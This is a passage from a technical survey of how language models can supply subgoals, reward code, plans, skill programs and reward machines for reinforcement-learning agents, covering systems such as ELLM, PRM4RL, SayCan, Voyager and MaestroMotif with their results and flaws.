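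About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% did not fit the situation, such as making a table without wood, but these accounted for only 1% of the rewards because the agent could rarely carry them out. Suggestions that made no sense, such as mining grass, did more harm. They were 16% of the total but accounted for 32% of the rewards, because the system counted a goal as achieved if the agent tried the action in front of the right object, even when the action was impossible.

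The prompt's worked examples also gave away six of the ten sensible goals for which agents earned rewards. In a preliminary check, Du and colleagues used a prompt that named only two goals but gave fuller instructions. Agents did about as well, even though the share of good suggestions fell to 34%. A missing suggestion can do lasting damage. For example, Codex never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone.

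Housekeep, the second test, is a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would expect them. ELLM prompted the language model with a yes-or-no question about each pair of object and place. In three of four rooms, ELLM's agents put more objects in the right places during pretraining than the other methods' agents. The language model identified 86% and 88% of the correct placements in the first two rooms, where the agents did best, but only 50% and 67% in the others.

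To test whether pretraining helps with later tasks, Du and colleagues trained new agents on seven Crafter tasks and let the pretrained policy choose half of their exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven. Training the pretrained policy further worked badly for every method, and agents often unlearned even how to move around. The researchers suspect that the sudden drop in reward caused this, since the new tasks gave rewards far less often than the suggested goals had.

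### The cost of asking

Querying the language model at each of 5 million training steps would have taken 27 hours, at 0.02 seconds per query, and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided most of these queries by saving the model's answers and reusing them. Crafter's captions list the kinds of object in view but not their number or position, so the same captions recur often. By the end of the project, a training run needed almost no new queries.

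Zheng and colleagues object that ELLM needs a language model call for each observation, which would mean billions of calls in NetHack. Saving the model's answers reduces the number of calls when captions recur, but comparing sentences still takes time. When Zheng and colleagues tried a standard sentence encoder, their system slowed from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even with saved vectors. At that speed, 2 billion steps would take more than 16 days instead of 20 hours. Without saved vectors, training slowed about a hundredfold.

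### Calling the model once

A language model can avoid both costs by writing code that proposes and detects the subgoals. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, describe a system called PRM4RL that gets everything it needs from one response by GPT-4o. The response contains

- a plan, written as a list of short phrases such as "move to object" and "grasp object";
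- a function Ψ(s) that reads the state s and returns the number of the current subtask;
- a function Φ(s) that returns the progress made so far, normally the number of finished subtasks plus the completed share of the current one.

The policy receives the current phrase as a vector, along with the state. The reward treats progress as a potential and adds a bonus b if the new state s′ meets the task's success condition:

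R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + b · [s′ is a success].

In an example task, a robot arm moves an object to a goal in four subtasks: reach, grasp, carry and release. An arm halfway through carrying has finished two subtasks and half of the third, so Φ is 2.5. The table shows the reward for three steps, excluding the success bonus, at the two discount factors that Zhang and colleagues used with different learning algorithms.

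| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Reward, γ = 0.99 | Reward, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand moves closer to the object | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.094 | −0.02 |
| The arm carries the object closer to the goal | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.074 | −0.42 |
| The arm drops the object | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.61 | −1.80 |

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, two benchmarks for simulated robot arms. PRM4RL learned faster and ended with higher success rates than the competing methods on nearly all the tasks. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the competing methods stayed below 15% while PRM4RL came close to 100%.

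The competing methods included Text2Reward and a modified ELLM. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ELLM with PRM4RL's plan and Ψ, and rewarded the agent for finishing each subtask. The comparison with ELLM therefore shows that rewarding progress within a subtask works better than rewarding only its completion, but it doesn't test text similarity. For Text2Reward, the researchers reused published rewards on seven tasks and generated new ones for the other eight.

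Other tests on Meta-World examined the parts of PRM4RL separately. Agents that received the plan's phrases but trained on the benchmark's expert-written reward did about as well as agents with the expert's reward alone, so naming the subtask added little without a suitable reward. Agents with PRM4RL's reward but no phrases learned more slowly and lost more of their skill on new tasks. When the researchers gave agents Φ itself as the reward at every step, total reward kept rising while the success rate rose and then fell, because an agent can collect more of this reward by staying close to the end of the task than by finishing it.

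### What the guarantee leaves out

The potential-based shaping theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but it doesn't establish how long an agent will take to find them. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the theorem as a guarantee of both optimality and convergence.

The last column of the table shows one way learning can suffer. With γ = 0.8, carrying the object closer to the goal earns −0.42, while standing still would earn −0.50. Moving is still the better choice, but the learner has to discover this from two negative rewards. The penalties grow with the number of subtasks, because a plan with more stages has larger potentials. Dividing Φ by the length of the plan would shrink the penalties, but it would also shrink the rewards for progress.

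The paper's appendix includes code that GPT-4o wrote for a task much like the one above. This code has worse problems, with errors in three places in its progress function.

- In the reaching stage, the code should compare the hand's distance from the object with the distance at the start. It computes both from the hand's current position, so they are equal and progress stays at 0 however close the hand gets.
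- In the carrying stage, the code uses the distance the object has already travelled in place of its original distance from the goal. If the arm has lifted the object 1 cm and the goal is 20 cm away, the completed share is 1 − 20/1 = −19, and Φ is −17.
- In the final stage, the code returns 1 instead of 4, so progress falls from nearly 3 to 1 as the object arrives.

With γ = 0.99, an arm that first lifts the object from a state with a potential of about 1 would get a reward of roughly −18. The best policy still lifts it, because the agent recovers the loss later in the episode, but an agent that has never finished the task has never experienced that recovery. The code is only one sampled response, and others may well be better. A designer who plotted Φ over one recorded successful episode would see all three faults before training.

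PRM4RL's formula also departs from the theorem by not setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.99, this hardly matters over 500 steps, because the extra term left in the return is less than 1% of the final potential, but after 20 steps it would be 82%.

A more serious restriction is that Ψ and Φ take only the current state as input. This is enough for moving an object, because its position shows which stages are over. But a task such as pressing a button that springs back and then returning the hand to where it started requires memory, so it needs something like a reward machine.

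### Detecting a subgoal by text or by code

Text similarity can handle goals that nobody anticipated, as long as a captioner describes what happened, but its mistakes depend on the wording. Du and colleagues measured these mistakes after replacing Crafter's exact captions with a captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. They ran a skilled agent through the game and recorded which goals each real achievement triggered. On average, the system missed 11% of achievements. It missed every case of "chop grass" because people had described the resulting sapling rather than the chopping. It also rewarded things that had not happened when two goals shared a word, so an agent that chopped a tree usually got credit for chopping grass as well. Pretraining still worked fairly well, but with fewer achievements than with exact captions.

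Checking subgoals with code produces different errors. In the PRM4RL example, the reaching stage ends once the hand is within 30 cm of the object, and the grasping stage ends once the object is higher than it was at the start, so knocking the object upwards counts as grasping it. But the rule is a single line that is easy to read, and changing it to check for contact is quick if the simulator reports contact. No comparable edit would fix a sentence encoder that confuses trees with grass.

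Code is therefore the better detector when the environment exposes the relevant variables and the designer can list the subgoals in advance. Text similarity makes sense for open-ended exploration in an environment that already produces captions, preferably with a separate check for goals that share words. Du and colleagues' test is worth running with either detector. It needs only recordings where the achieved subgoals are known, and it shows which subgoals the detector confuses before an agent learns to exploit the confusion.

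### Improving on the model's subgoals

In ELLM and PRM4RL, the agent cannot correct a poor subgoal. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) lets the learner replace the language model's choices with its own. Its environment, TextCraft, is a text game where the agent collects materials and follows recipes to make a given item, and gets a reward only for the finished item.

The language model takes 50 recorded games as input and writes two functions. One splits any recording into segments that each end at a subgoal, and the other checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. The system doesn't call the language model again after it has these functions. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals were to hold one log, then six planks, then the trapdoor.

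Two small networks then learn from the divided recordings. The "manager" proposes the next subgoal and the "employee" acts to reach it. They begin by imitating the recordings, then practise by trial and error in a learned simulation of the game. The employee learns from attempts that reach the subgoal, giving more weight to short ones. The manager learns from attempts that produce the final item, so it gets no reward for proposing subgoals the employee can't reach and shifts to easier ones.

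SCOPE's two trained networks made the requested item in 56% of games. ADaPT, which has a language model plan during play, did so in 52% with GPT-3.5 and 58% with GPT-4o. SCOPE's networks have 11 million parameters and took 3 seconds per game, compared with 164 seconds for ADaPT with GPT-3.5. Newer language models would probably plan better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, but calling one at every decision would still be slow.

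Further experiments show what the subgoals contributed:

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| SCOPE | 56% |
| Subgoals designed by a person | 58% |
| No subgoals, same network and training as the employee | 28% |
| Fixed subgoals from recordings, with no manager to adapt them | 24% |
| A quarter of the item names in the subgoals swapped for others | 9% |

The language model's subgoals were nearly as good as a person's, but misleading subgoals were much worse than none. Longer plans are also more likely to fail. An agent that reaches each subgoal 90% of the time completes five in a row 59% of the time, and at 95% it completes them 77% of the time. This may explain why a fixed list did so poorly, since after one failure the rest of the list no longer fits the agent's situation.

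SCOPE uses the language model only once, but it also needs many recordings of play. Lu and colleagues used 500,000, generated by a program that worked out the best sequence of actions from the recipes and replaced 10% of the actions with random ones. Anyone who has such a program can already solve the game, so SCOPE is more attractive where a large archive of human play exists and the aim is a small, fast agent.

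### Goals that guide without paying

An agent can also use goals without being rewarded for reaching them. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a function that reads a description of the current scene and returns three goals with priority weights, which the policy receives as input. The language model revises the priorities every 2 million steps. The researchers describe no extra reward for reaching the goals, so wrongly detecting that a goal has been reached cannot give the agent reward.

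Each goal also restricts which actions the agent may take. A language model marks the actions relevant to the goal, and the system saves the answer and blocks all other actions. The restriction is off at the start of training, tightens until 40% of the way through, then loosens until it disappears at 80%. This schedule gives the agent time to find useful actions that the language model wrongly excluded.

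Qi and colleagues compared the method, SGRL, with others on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. The score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements, so an agent gains more from a first success on a rare achievement than from perfecting a common one. These are the results after 5 million steps:

| Method | Score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 |
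| ELLM, queried every 200 steps | 28.4% | 90 |
| PPO without a language model | 24.8% | 13,530 |

SGRL's agents also collected a diamond, the deepest achievement, after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the others did so within 5 million. However, the comparison gives each method the same number of steps, not the same time. SGRL needs about 45 minutes for 5 million steps, and plain PPO could take more than 36 million in that time. SGRL's lead is meaningful if steps are hard to collect, as on a real robot. In a simulator this fast, a fair test would also let PPO run for as long as SGRL does. The table also uses a weaker version of ELLM than the original, since its goals could be 200 steps out of date.

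After 10 million steps, SGRL scored 43.9%. It scored 35.3% without goal priorities and 40.0% without action restrictions, which suggests that ranking the goals mattered more than restricting the actions. With a restriction that never loosened, it scored 38.5%, slightly worse than with no restriction.

### Agents that write their own subgoals

If the learning agent is itself a language model, it can propose subgoals as part of its ordinary output. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents for tasks that take many turns. At each turn, the agent writes the word SWITCH or KEEP, then its current subgoal, then an action. For the task of cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, it might keep the subgoal of finding a cup for several turns, then switch to cleaning it. The agent decides for itself when a subgoal is over, so there is no separate detector. The only reward comes from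 the task.

An agent that chooses its own subgoals can fail by choosing a bad one, giving up a good one too soon or taking poor actions toward it. Ordinary training gives one learning signal per turn, which doesn't separate these mistakes. Peng and colleagues compute three advantages, one for each kind of decision. An advantage is an estimate of how much better a decision was than the average decision at that point.

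The advantage for an action compares results within the stretch of turns that share a subgoal. The advantage for a subgoal treats that whole stretch as one long step. If the stretch lasts n turns, earns a discounted reward of R and leads from state s to state s′, its basic term is

R + γⁿV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal. The full estimate also adds weighted terms from later stretches.

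The third advantage is for the choice between SWITCH and KEEP. Let G be the expected return from choosing a new subgoal minus the expected return from keeping the old one, and let β be the probability that the agent switches. The advantage is (1 − β)G if the agent switched and −βG if it did not. For example, suppose a new subgoal would lead to success 70% of the time and the old one 50% of the time, so G is 0.2, and the agent switches with probability 0.2. Switching then has an advantage of 0.16 and keeping has an advantage of −0.04, so training makes a switch more likely in similar situations.

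Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two text environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO, the strongest earlier method | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER passed an 80% success rate on ALFWorld after about 50 rounds of training, while PPO took about 140. Its gain over GiGPO was larger on chores with several dependent parts. When the agent had to find two objects and put both away, HiPER succeeded 95.5% of the time and GiGPO 79.2%. Early in training, HiPER's agents switched subgoals more and more often, then settled into keeping each one for several turns.

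This scheme never checks against the environment whether a subgoal has been met. If the agent treats a dirty cup as clean and moves on, the only signal that can correct it is the failure of the whole chore. That signal is enough when some attempts succeed from the start, as they did here, where the untrained model already completed one chore in seven. An agent that never succeeds at first, like most of those on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, would learn nothing this way and would need a reward for the subgoals.

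## Carrying out the model's plans with skills or programs

In most of the systems described so far, the language model's subgoals guide training, and a trained policy chooses the actions. The model's plan can also direct the agent's behaviour, with a skill or program carrying out each step. Any learning then happens only within the individual skills. The plan needs no reward, but a mistake in it directly affects what the agent does.

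### Choosing a skill that is useful and possible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, which lets a mobile robot follow requests in an office kitchen. The robot has a library of skills with names such as "find a sponge". SayCan does not let the language model write its plan freely. It computes the probability the model assigns to each skill's name as the next line of the plan, multiplies this by the skill's estimated chance of success and executes the skill with the highest product:

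chosen skill = argmax p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

Here i is the instruction and the steps so far, ℓ is a skill's name, s is the current state and c is the event that the skill succeeds. If a failed skill contributes nothing, the product estimates the probability that the skill will make progress on the request.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot is facing an empty counter. With these illustrative numbers, it looks for a sponge:

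| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt and scores every skill again. Picking up the sponge is now much more likely to succeed because it is in view. The loop ends when "done" scores highest.

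Reinforcement learning provides the estimate of a skill's chance of success. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, a skill's expected return is its probability of success. Ahn and colleagues trained networks to estimate this return from camera images. They trained the skills by reinforcement learning or by imitating demonstrations, and imitation worked better at the time.

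On 101 requests in a mock kitchen where its skills had been trained, SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model, chose a correct plan for 84% and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen the rates were 81% and 60%, so the extra failures came mostly from the skills. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, only 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates helped most when the robot started partway through a task, where they raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%.

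These results are now mainly of historical interest. The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping after the first of two objects. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. SayCan also never checks whether a skill worked, and a better language model would not fix that. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists it as picked up. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, adds reports from success detectors to the prompt.

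### Programs that call the robot's functions

A list of skill names cannot express "move the can a bit to the right" unless someone has built a skill for that. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, have Codex write a Python program instead. The program might look like this:

```python
x, y = get_pos("can")
put_first_on_second("can", (x + 0.1, y))
```

The first function gets the can's position from an object detector, and the second picks up an object and places it at a target. The program can do arithmetic on positions, repeat a movement until the camera detects something, or call a function that has not been defined yet. The system finds any undefined functions and prompts the model to write them.

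In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared these programs with text plans and with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The prompt for the programs contained one worked example per task. The table shows success rates.

| Test | Type of task | CLIPort | Text plan | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and objects | Several steps | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
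| | Precise placement | 97.3% | Not applicable | 89.3% |
| New objects or locations | Several steps | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| | Precise placement | 0% | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| New instructions as well | Several steps | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| | Precise placement | 0.01% | Not applicable | 62.0% |

The trained policy was best at precise placement in familiar conditions but did badly when anything changed. However, the programs had the advantage of not having to work out how to grasp a block. Such programs can only use the movements and measurements that their functions provide, which probably explains much of why they did worse than Language to Rewards in Yu and colleagues' tests.

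### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) applies the same idea to Minecraft and saves the programs that work. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the player's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript program for it. Voyager runs the program and returns any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4, which revises the program. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, received an error message that no such item existed, and revised the program to craft a wooden axe.

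After each attempt, GPT-4 is prompted separately to judge from the player's inventory and surroundings whether the task is complete. If so, Voyager stores the program in a library, indexed by a description of what it does. If four rounds fail, Voyager moves on to another task. When GPT-4 writes a new program, its prompt includes the five most relevant programs from the library, which the new program can call.

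Voyager accumulates programs in a process that Wang and colleagues call lifelong learning, but it trains no policy weights and does not change GPT-4. This approach requires an interface that few environments have. Voyager receives the game state as text and acts through Mineflayer, a programming library with high-level commands for controlling the player, so it never has to interpret the screen or learn low-level controls.

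Wang and colleagues gave each method three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in every run and a diamond tool in one. Without the library it never made a diamond tool, but a single success in three runs is weak evidence of a difference. A test in a new world gave stronger evidence. Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, averaging 19 rounds, while the version without a library succeeded in two, averaging 36.

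Without the completion check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The check was sometimes wrong, for example when it failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

A good skill library can help an agent complete hard tasks reliably. In *Odyssey* (2024), an agent with a library of Minecraft skills obtained a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of runs and within ten minutes in 92.5%. More recent work gives running programs more feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a type of controller that can respond to that feedback.

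### Learning only the parts that involve contact

Putting a nut on a peg requires small corrections as the parts touch, and these are hard to program. *Plan-Seq-Learn* (Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning for this part and other software for the rest.

GPT-4 first writes a list of stages, each with an object or place and a condition that ends the stage. For a task with two nuts and two pegs, the stages are grasping the gold nut, placing it on the gold peg, and then doing the same with the silver nut and peg. At the start of each stage, a vision model locates the object, and a motion planner, which searches for a path without collisions, moves the arm close to it. A learned policy then takes over, using a camera view of the area around the gripper. When the object's estimated position shows that the stage is complete, the motion planner moves the arm into position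 for the next stage.

One policy handles every stage and trains on the benchmark's own reward, so nobody has to write a reward for each stage. The plan also makes learning easier because the agent starts each stage beside the right object instead of having to find it by trial and error.

Dalal and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with 10,000 training episodes per task. They compared it with reinforcement learning alone and with their own version of SayCan, which used scripted skills for picking and placing:

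| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | SayCan with scripted skills | Plan-Seq-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 6% | 56% | 98% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 2% | 27% | 97% |
| Put both nuts on their pegs | 0% | 23% | 96% |
| Complete ten kitchen stages | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A plan with scripted skills was enough for the can, and training did not improve the result, but most of the improvement on the nuts came from training. The comparison does not show how SayCan would have done with learned skills.

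Training also made the system less sensitive to errors in vision. When the researchers added small random errors to the estimated positions in the can task, the scripted skills' success rate fell to 27%, while Plan-Seq-Learn's stayed at 100%. Both failed when the errors were large enough. Replacing the test for the end of a stage with a fixed limit of 25 steps reduced success on the can task to 69%.

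### Training the skills and writing the program that switches between them

Plan-Seq-Learn still needs a reward from the environment. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) use a language model to produce both the skills' rewards and the program that combines the skills. They describe five NetHack skills in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and identifying items at altars. They then use Motif's preference training to turn each description into a reward model. The language model also writes code that determines when each skill can start and stop, and a program that switches between skills during training.

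The agent failed to learn most of the skills when it trained each one in separate episodes, without this switching program. With switching, it first learned to explore and use stairs, then used those skills to reach places where it could practise trading.

After training, a user can describe a new task, and Llama 3.1 405B writes a new switching program for it. The model tests the program in a small simulation that it also writes, and revises it up to three times. This requires no further training and uses about 9,000 tokens, which cost a few cents. Methods that trained an agent for each task needed several GPU-days each time.

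| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Trained on task reward and game score | Llama acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed three multi-part tasks, at rates of 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9%. Motif never completed any of them, and neither did Llama when it chose actions directly. The people who designed the skills also wrote the tasks, which favours MaestroMotif, but giving Motif or Llama the same background knowledge barely changed their results.

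One published program shows how code can make up for a skill's limitation and how it can fail. The task is to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then go to Delphi. The skill for going down does not choose between the two staircases on the level where the Mines branch off, so if the agent takes the wrong one, the program sends it back up to try again. But it also marks the food as eaten as soon as it selects the exploration skill, without checking that the agent ate. The model's own test could easily miss this error because the same model wrote the simulated game.

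### Letting the language model choose every action

The simplest design, ReAct, has no skills, stored programs or training. The language model writes out its reasoning, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats. Researchers often use ReAct as a baseline. In Wang and colleagues' Minecraft test, the ReAct agent never made even a wooden tool. The last column of the NetHack table shows Llama using the same method.

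More recent tests gave similar results. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared ReAct with a deep Q-network (a standard learning agent) trained with their generated reward machines. The trained agent did better on every size of DoorKey grid. It also solved three harder MiniGrid tasks on which ReAct made no progress, including one where the key to the second door is behind the first.

Reasoning models do better, but can be slow. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini several levels of BabyAI, a set of grid worlds similar to MiniGrid, and asked for a complete sequence of moves. The model solved the levels that required only picking up a key or unlocking a door. On three levels with several rooms, it used 30,000 to 50,000 tokens per level, often took about three minutes to answer, and failed at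 least two of the levels.

The researchers' own system, TheoryCoder-2, writes a program that predicts what each action does, then uses that program to search for a plan. It solved two of the three levels. Across all five BabyAI levels, it used about 49,000 tokens, compared with 129,000 for o4-mini, because it could reuse what it had written for the easy levels. The study did not include policies trained by reinforcement learning.

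Models have improved a lot since o4-mini came out in April 2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often. Running a current model directly on a few dozen episodes is an easy first test before building anything else. Even if the model succeeds, it may be too slow. At two seconds per call, an episode of 1,000 steps takes 33 minutes, and two seconds is too long for a robot arm that needs ten commands a second.

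### When a plan is enough and when to train

Whether a plan or program is enough depends mainly on how reliable the skills are, so the designer should test each skill separately first. A ten-stage task succeeds 90% of the time only if each stage succeeds about 99% of the time.

A better language model will not supply a missing skill. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan by giving it their names, success estimates and an example in the prompt. All 21 of its plans for the new requests were correct, but the robot carried out only 33% of them because the drawer policy was unreliable. SayCan's rule also always chooses the skill with the highest product, however low, so it cannot indicate that nothing in the library fits. A simple safeguard would be to have the robot ask for help when the highest product is below a set minimum.

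Training is most useful for movements that depend on contact, balance or precise timing. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other inputs, describes the main difficulty for robot programs as the mismatch between discrete code and continuous, unpredictable physical motion. It makes sense to train only these difficult movements and leave the rest of the task to a plan, as Plan-Seq-Learn does.

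The choice also depends on how varied the tasks will be. If the agent will do many different tasks in one environment, a set of skills can be trained once and reused by a program written for each task, as in MaestroMotif. If the agent will repeat a single task millions of times, it may be worth spending several GPU-days training a policy for that task, because the policy can then run without calling a language model.

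## Turning a task description into a reward machine

One of MaestroMotif's programs marked the food as eaten before the agent had eaten it, and nothing outside the program kept track of what had happened. A reward machine keeps this record explicitly, as a short list of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. It also gives rewards during the task, so the agent can learn the behaviour each stage requires.

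### Stages, events and rewards

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine as a list of five items:

(U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ)

U is a finite set of stages, u₀ is the starting stage and F contains the final stages, where the task ends. If the machine is in stage u and σ is the set of events that are true at this step, δᵤ(u, σ) is the next stage and δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward. The labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns σ for one step in the environment. In the general version, each stage has its own reward function, which can, for example, penalise effort at every step.

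The running example is an office where the agent has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving with the coffee and 0 for arriving without it. If the agent observes only its position, the same step onto the desk's square earns 1 or 0 depending on where the agent went earlier. If half of its arrivals followed a trip to the coffee machine, the agent values that step at 0.5 whether or not it has the coffee, so it has no reason to fetch the coffee first.

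Adding the stage to the agent's state removes the ambiguity. The state becomes the pair (s, u), with transition probabilities

T((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard algorithm can learn from it. The agent learns that arriving at the desk is worth 1 in the stage "has coffee" and 0 in the stage before. If the desk is ten steps from the coffee machine and γ is 0.99, picking up the coffee is worth about 0.9. PRM4RL, the system of Zhang and colleagues, cannot tell these two arrivals apart here, because its subtask function takes only the current state as input.

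Knowing the reward machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute what the machine would have done from every other stage and train on those imagined steps too. So an agent that reaches the desk without coffee also learns how to get there once it has some. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points. Agents trained this way completed about nine laps per episode. Agents with a separate policy for each transition completed about six, because each policy drove the robot to its own point at full speed and the robot then overshot.

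### One episode of UnlockPickup

In the MiniGrid task UnlockPickup, the agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and pick up a box in the next room. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a reward machine for this task that gives 0.1 for picking up the key and −0.1 for losing it. The other two rewards below come from their machines for similar tasks.

```
stage 0 -> stage 1   the agent holds the key             +0.1
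stage 1 -> stage 0   the agent no longer holds the key   -0.1
stage 1 -> stage 2   the door is open                    +0.2
stage 2 -> stage 3   the agent holds the box             +1.0
```

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. An episode might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Stage | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Picks up the key | 0 → 1 | +0.1 |
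| 12 | Drops the key | 1 → 0 | −0.1 |
| 13 | Picks it up again | 0 → 1 | +0.1 |
| 22 | Opens the door | 1 → 2 | +0.2 |
| 25 | Drops the key | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | Picks up the box | 2 → 3 | +1.0 |

The machine's rewards add up to 1.3, the same as if the agent had not dropped the key at step 12. ARM-FM also adds the environment's own reward, which would be another 0.91 under DoorKey's formula with a limit of 300 steps.

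The agent drops the key twice. The first drop is a setback, but the second is necessary because a MiniGrid agent can carry only one object. A flat penalty for dropping the key would punish both.

GPT-4o's first machine for this task had no edge for a dropped key, and a person had to point this out. Without that edge, an agent that dropped the key would stay in stage 1, and its policy would still receive the instruction for opening the door. An edge back to stage 0 with no penalty would be worse, because the agent could earn 0.1 each time it dropped the key and picked it up again.

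### What a finite machine cannot express

A reward machine with finitely many stages has finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that it can express a history-dependent reward only if regular expressions can distinguish the histories that should earn different rewards. Regular expressions describe patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. For example, a machine with four stages can reward an agent for making three deliveries, but no finite machine can reward it for returning exactly as many boxes as it took if that number has no upper limit.

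Instructions about endless behaviour are also a problem. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", can state them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) lists periodic tasks among the logic's uses. One such task is to visit a charging station repeatedly, forever. Suppose a reward machine gives 1 for each visit, the agent visits every ten steps and γ is 0.99. An agent that stops visiting after 1,000 steps fails the task completely but loses only about 0.004% of its discounted return.

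Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that temporal logic and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot. For example, a reward machine can give more reward for more deliveries, whereas a temporal logic formula is either true or false for a whole run.

The limit also depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that finite reward machines are enough for all such temporal objectives if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines a reward machine with an ω-regular objective in a single machine. Most tasks that researchers have given to language models end within a fixed number of steps, so the limit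 on counting matters more for them than the limit on endless behaviour.

### Giving a solver a hint

The most cautious approach uses a language model to help another program find the reward machine. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) starts with an environment that already gives rewards according to a reward machine the agent does not know. A solver looks for the smallest machine that explains the events and rewards so far. Many machines fit the data from a few episodes, so the solver uses a hint from GPT-3.5 to narrow the search.

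The hint is an automaton that accepts sequences of events that might earn a reward and rejects those that cannot. In the researchers' example, a car has to turn right at a junction. They prompt GPT-3.5 to act as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps of the turn. The model then matches each step to events such as a green light or a pedestrian on the right, and derives the automaton's states and transitions.

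The solver tries machines with one stage, then two, and so on. For each size, it builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some machine of that size fits both the recorded episodes and the hint. The agent trains with the resulting machine until an episode's rewards differ from the machine's. The solver adds that episode to its record and searches again, and the agent resets its value estimates.

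If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the hint rejects, the hint must be wrong. The system then shows GPT-3.5 the sequence and requests a new automaton. It does this up to a fixed number of times, then continues without a hint. In one test, the hint required the car to pass through a particular junction, although the true machine rewarded reaching the destination by any route. GPT-3.5 dropped this requirement after seeing the counterexample.

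Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues proved that, because the system can discard bad hints, the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough, however poor GPT-3.5's answers are. In two small driving tasks, with five runs each, the hints sped up learning by about 30%. If the system did not revise a wrong hint, learning could take longer than with no hint. The method cannot supply a reward where the environment has none, and an agent that rarely earns a reward will also rarely refute a bad hint.

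### Asking yes-or-no questions

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model for even less. A learning algorithm builds the automaton, and the model only answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a given sequence fits the task description. In the paper's test, a robot in a grid world has to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava. If it steps in blue water, it has to dry off on a green tile before charging.

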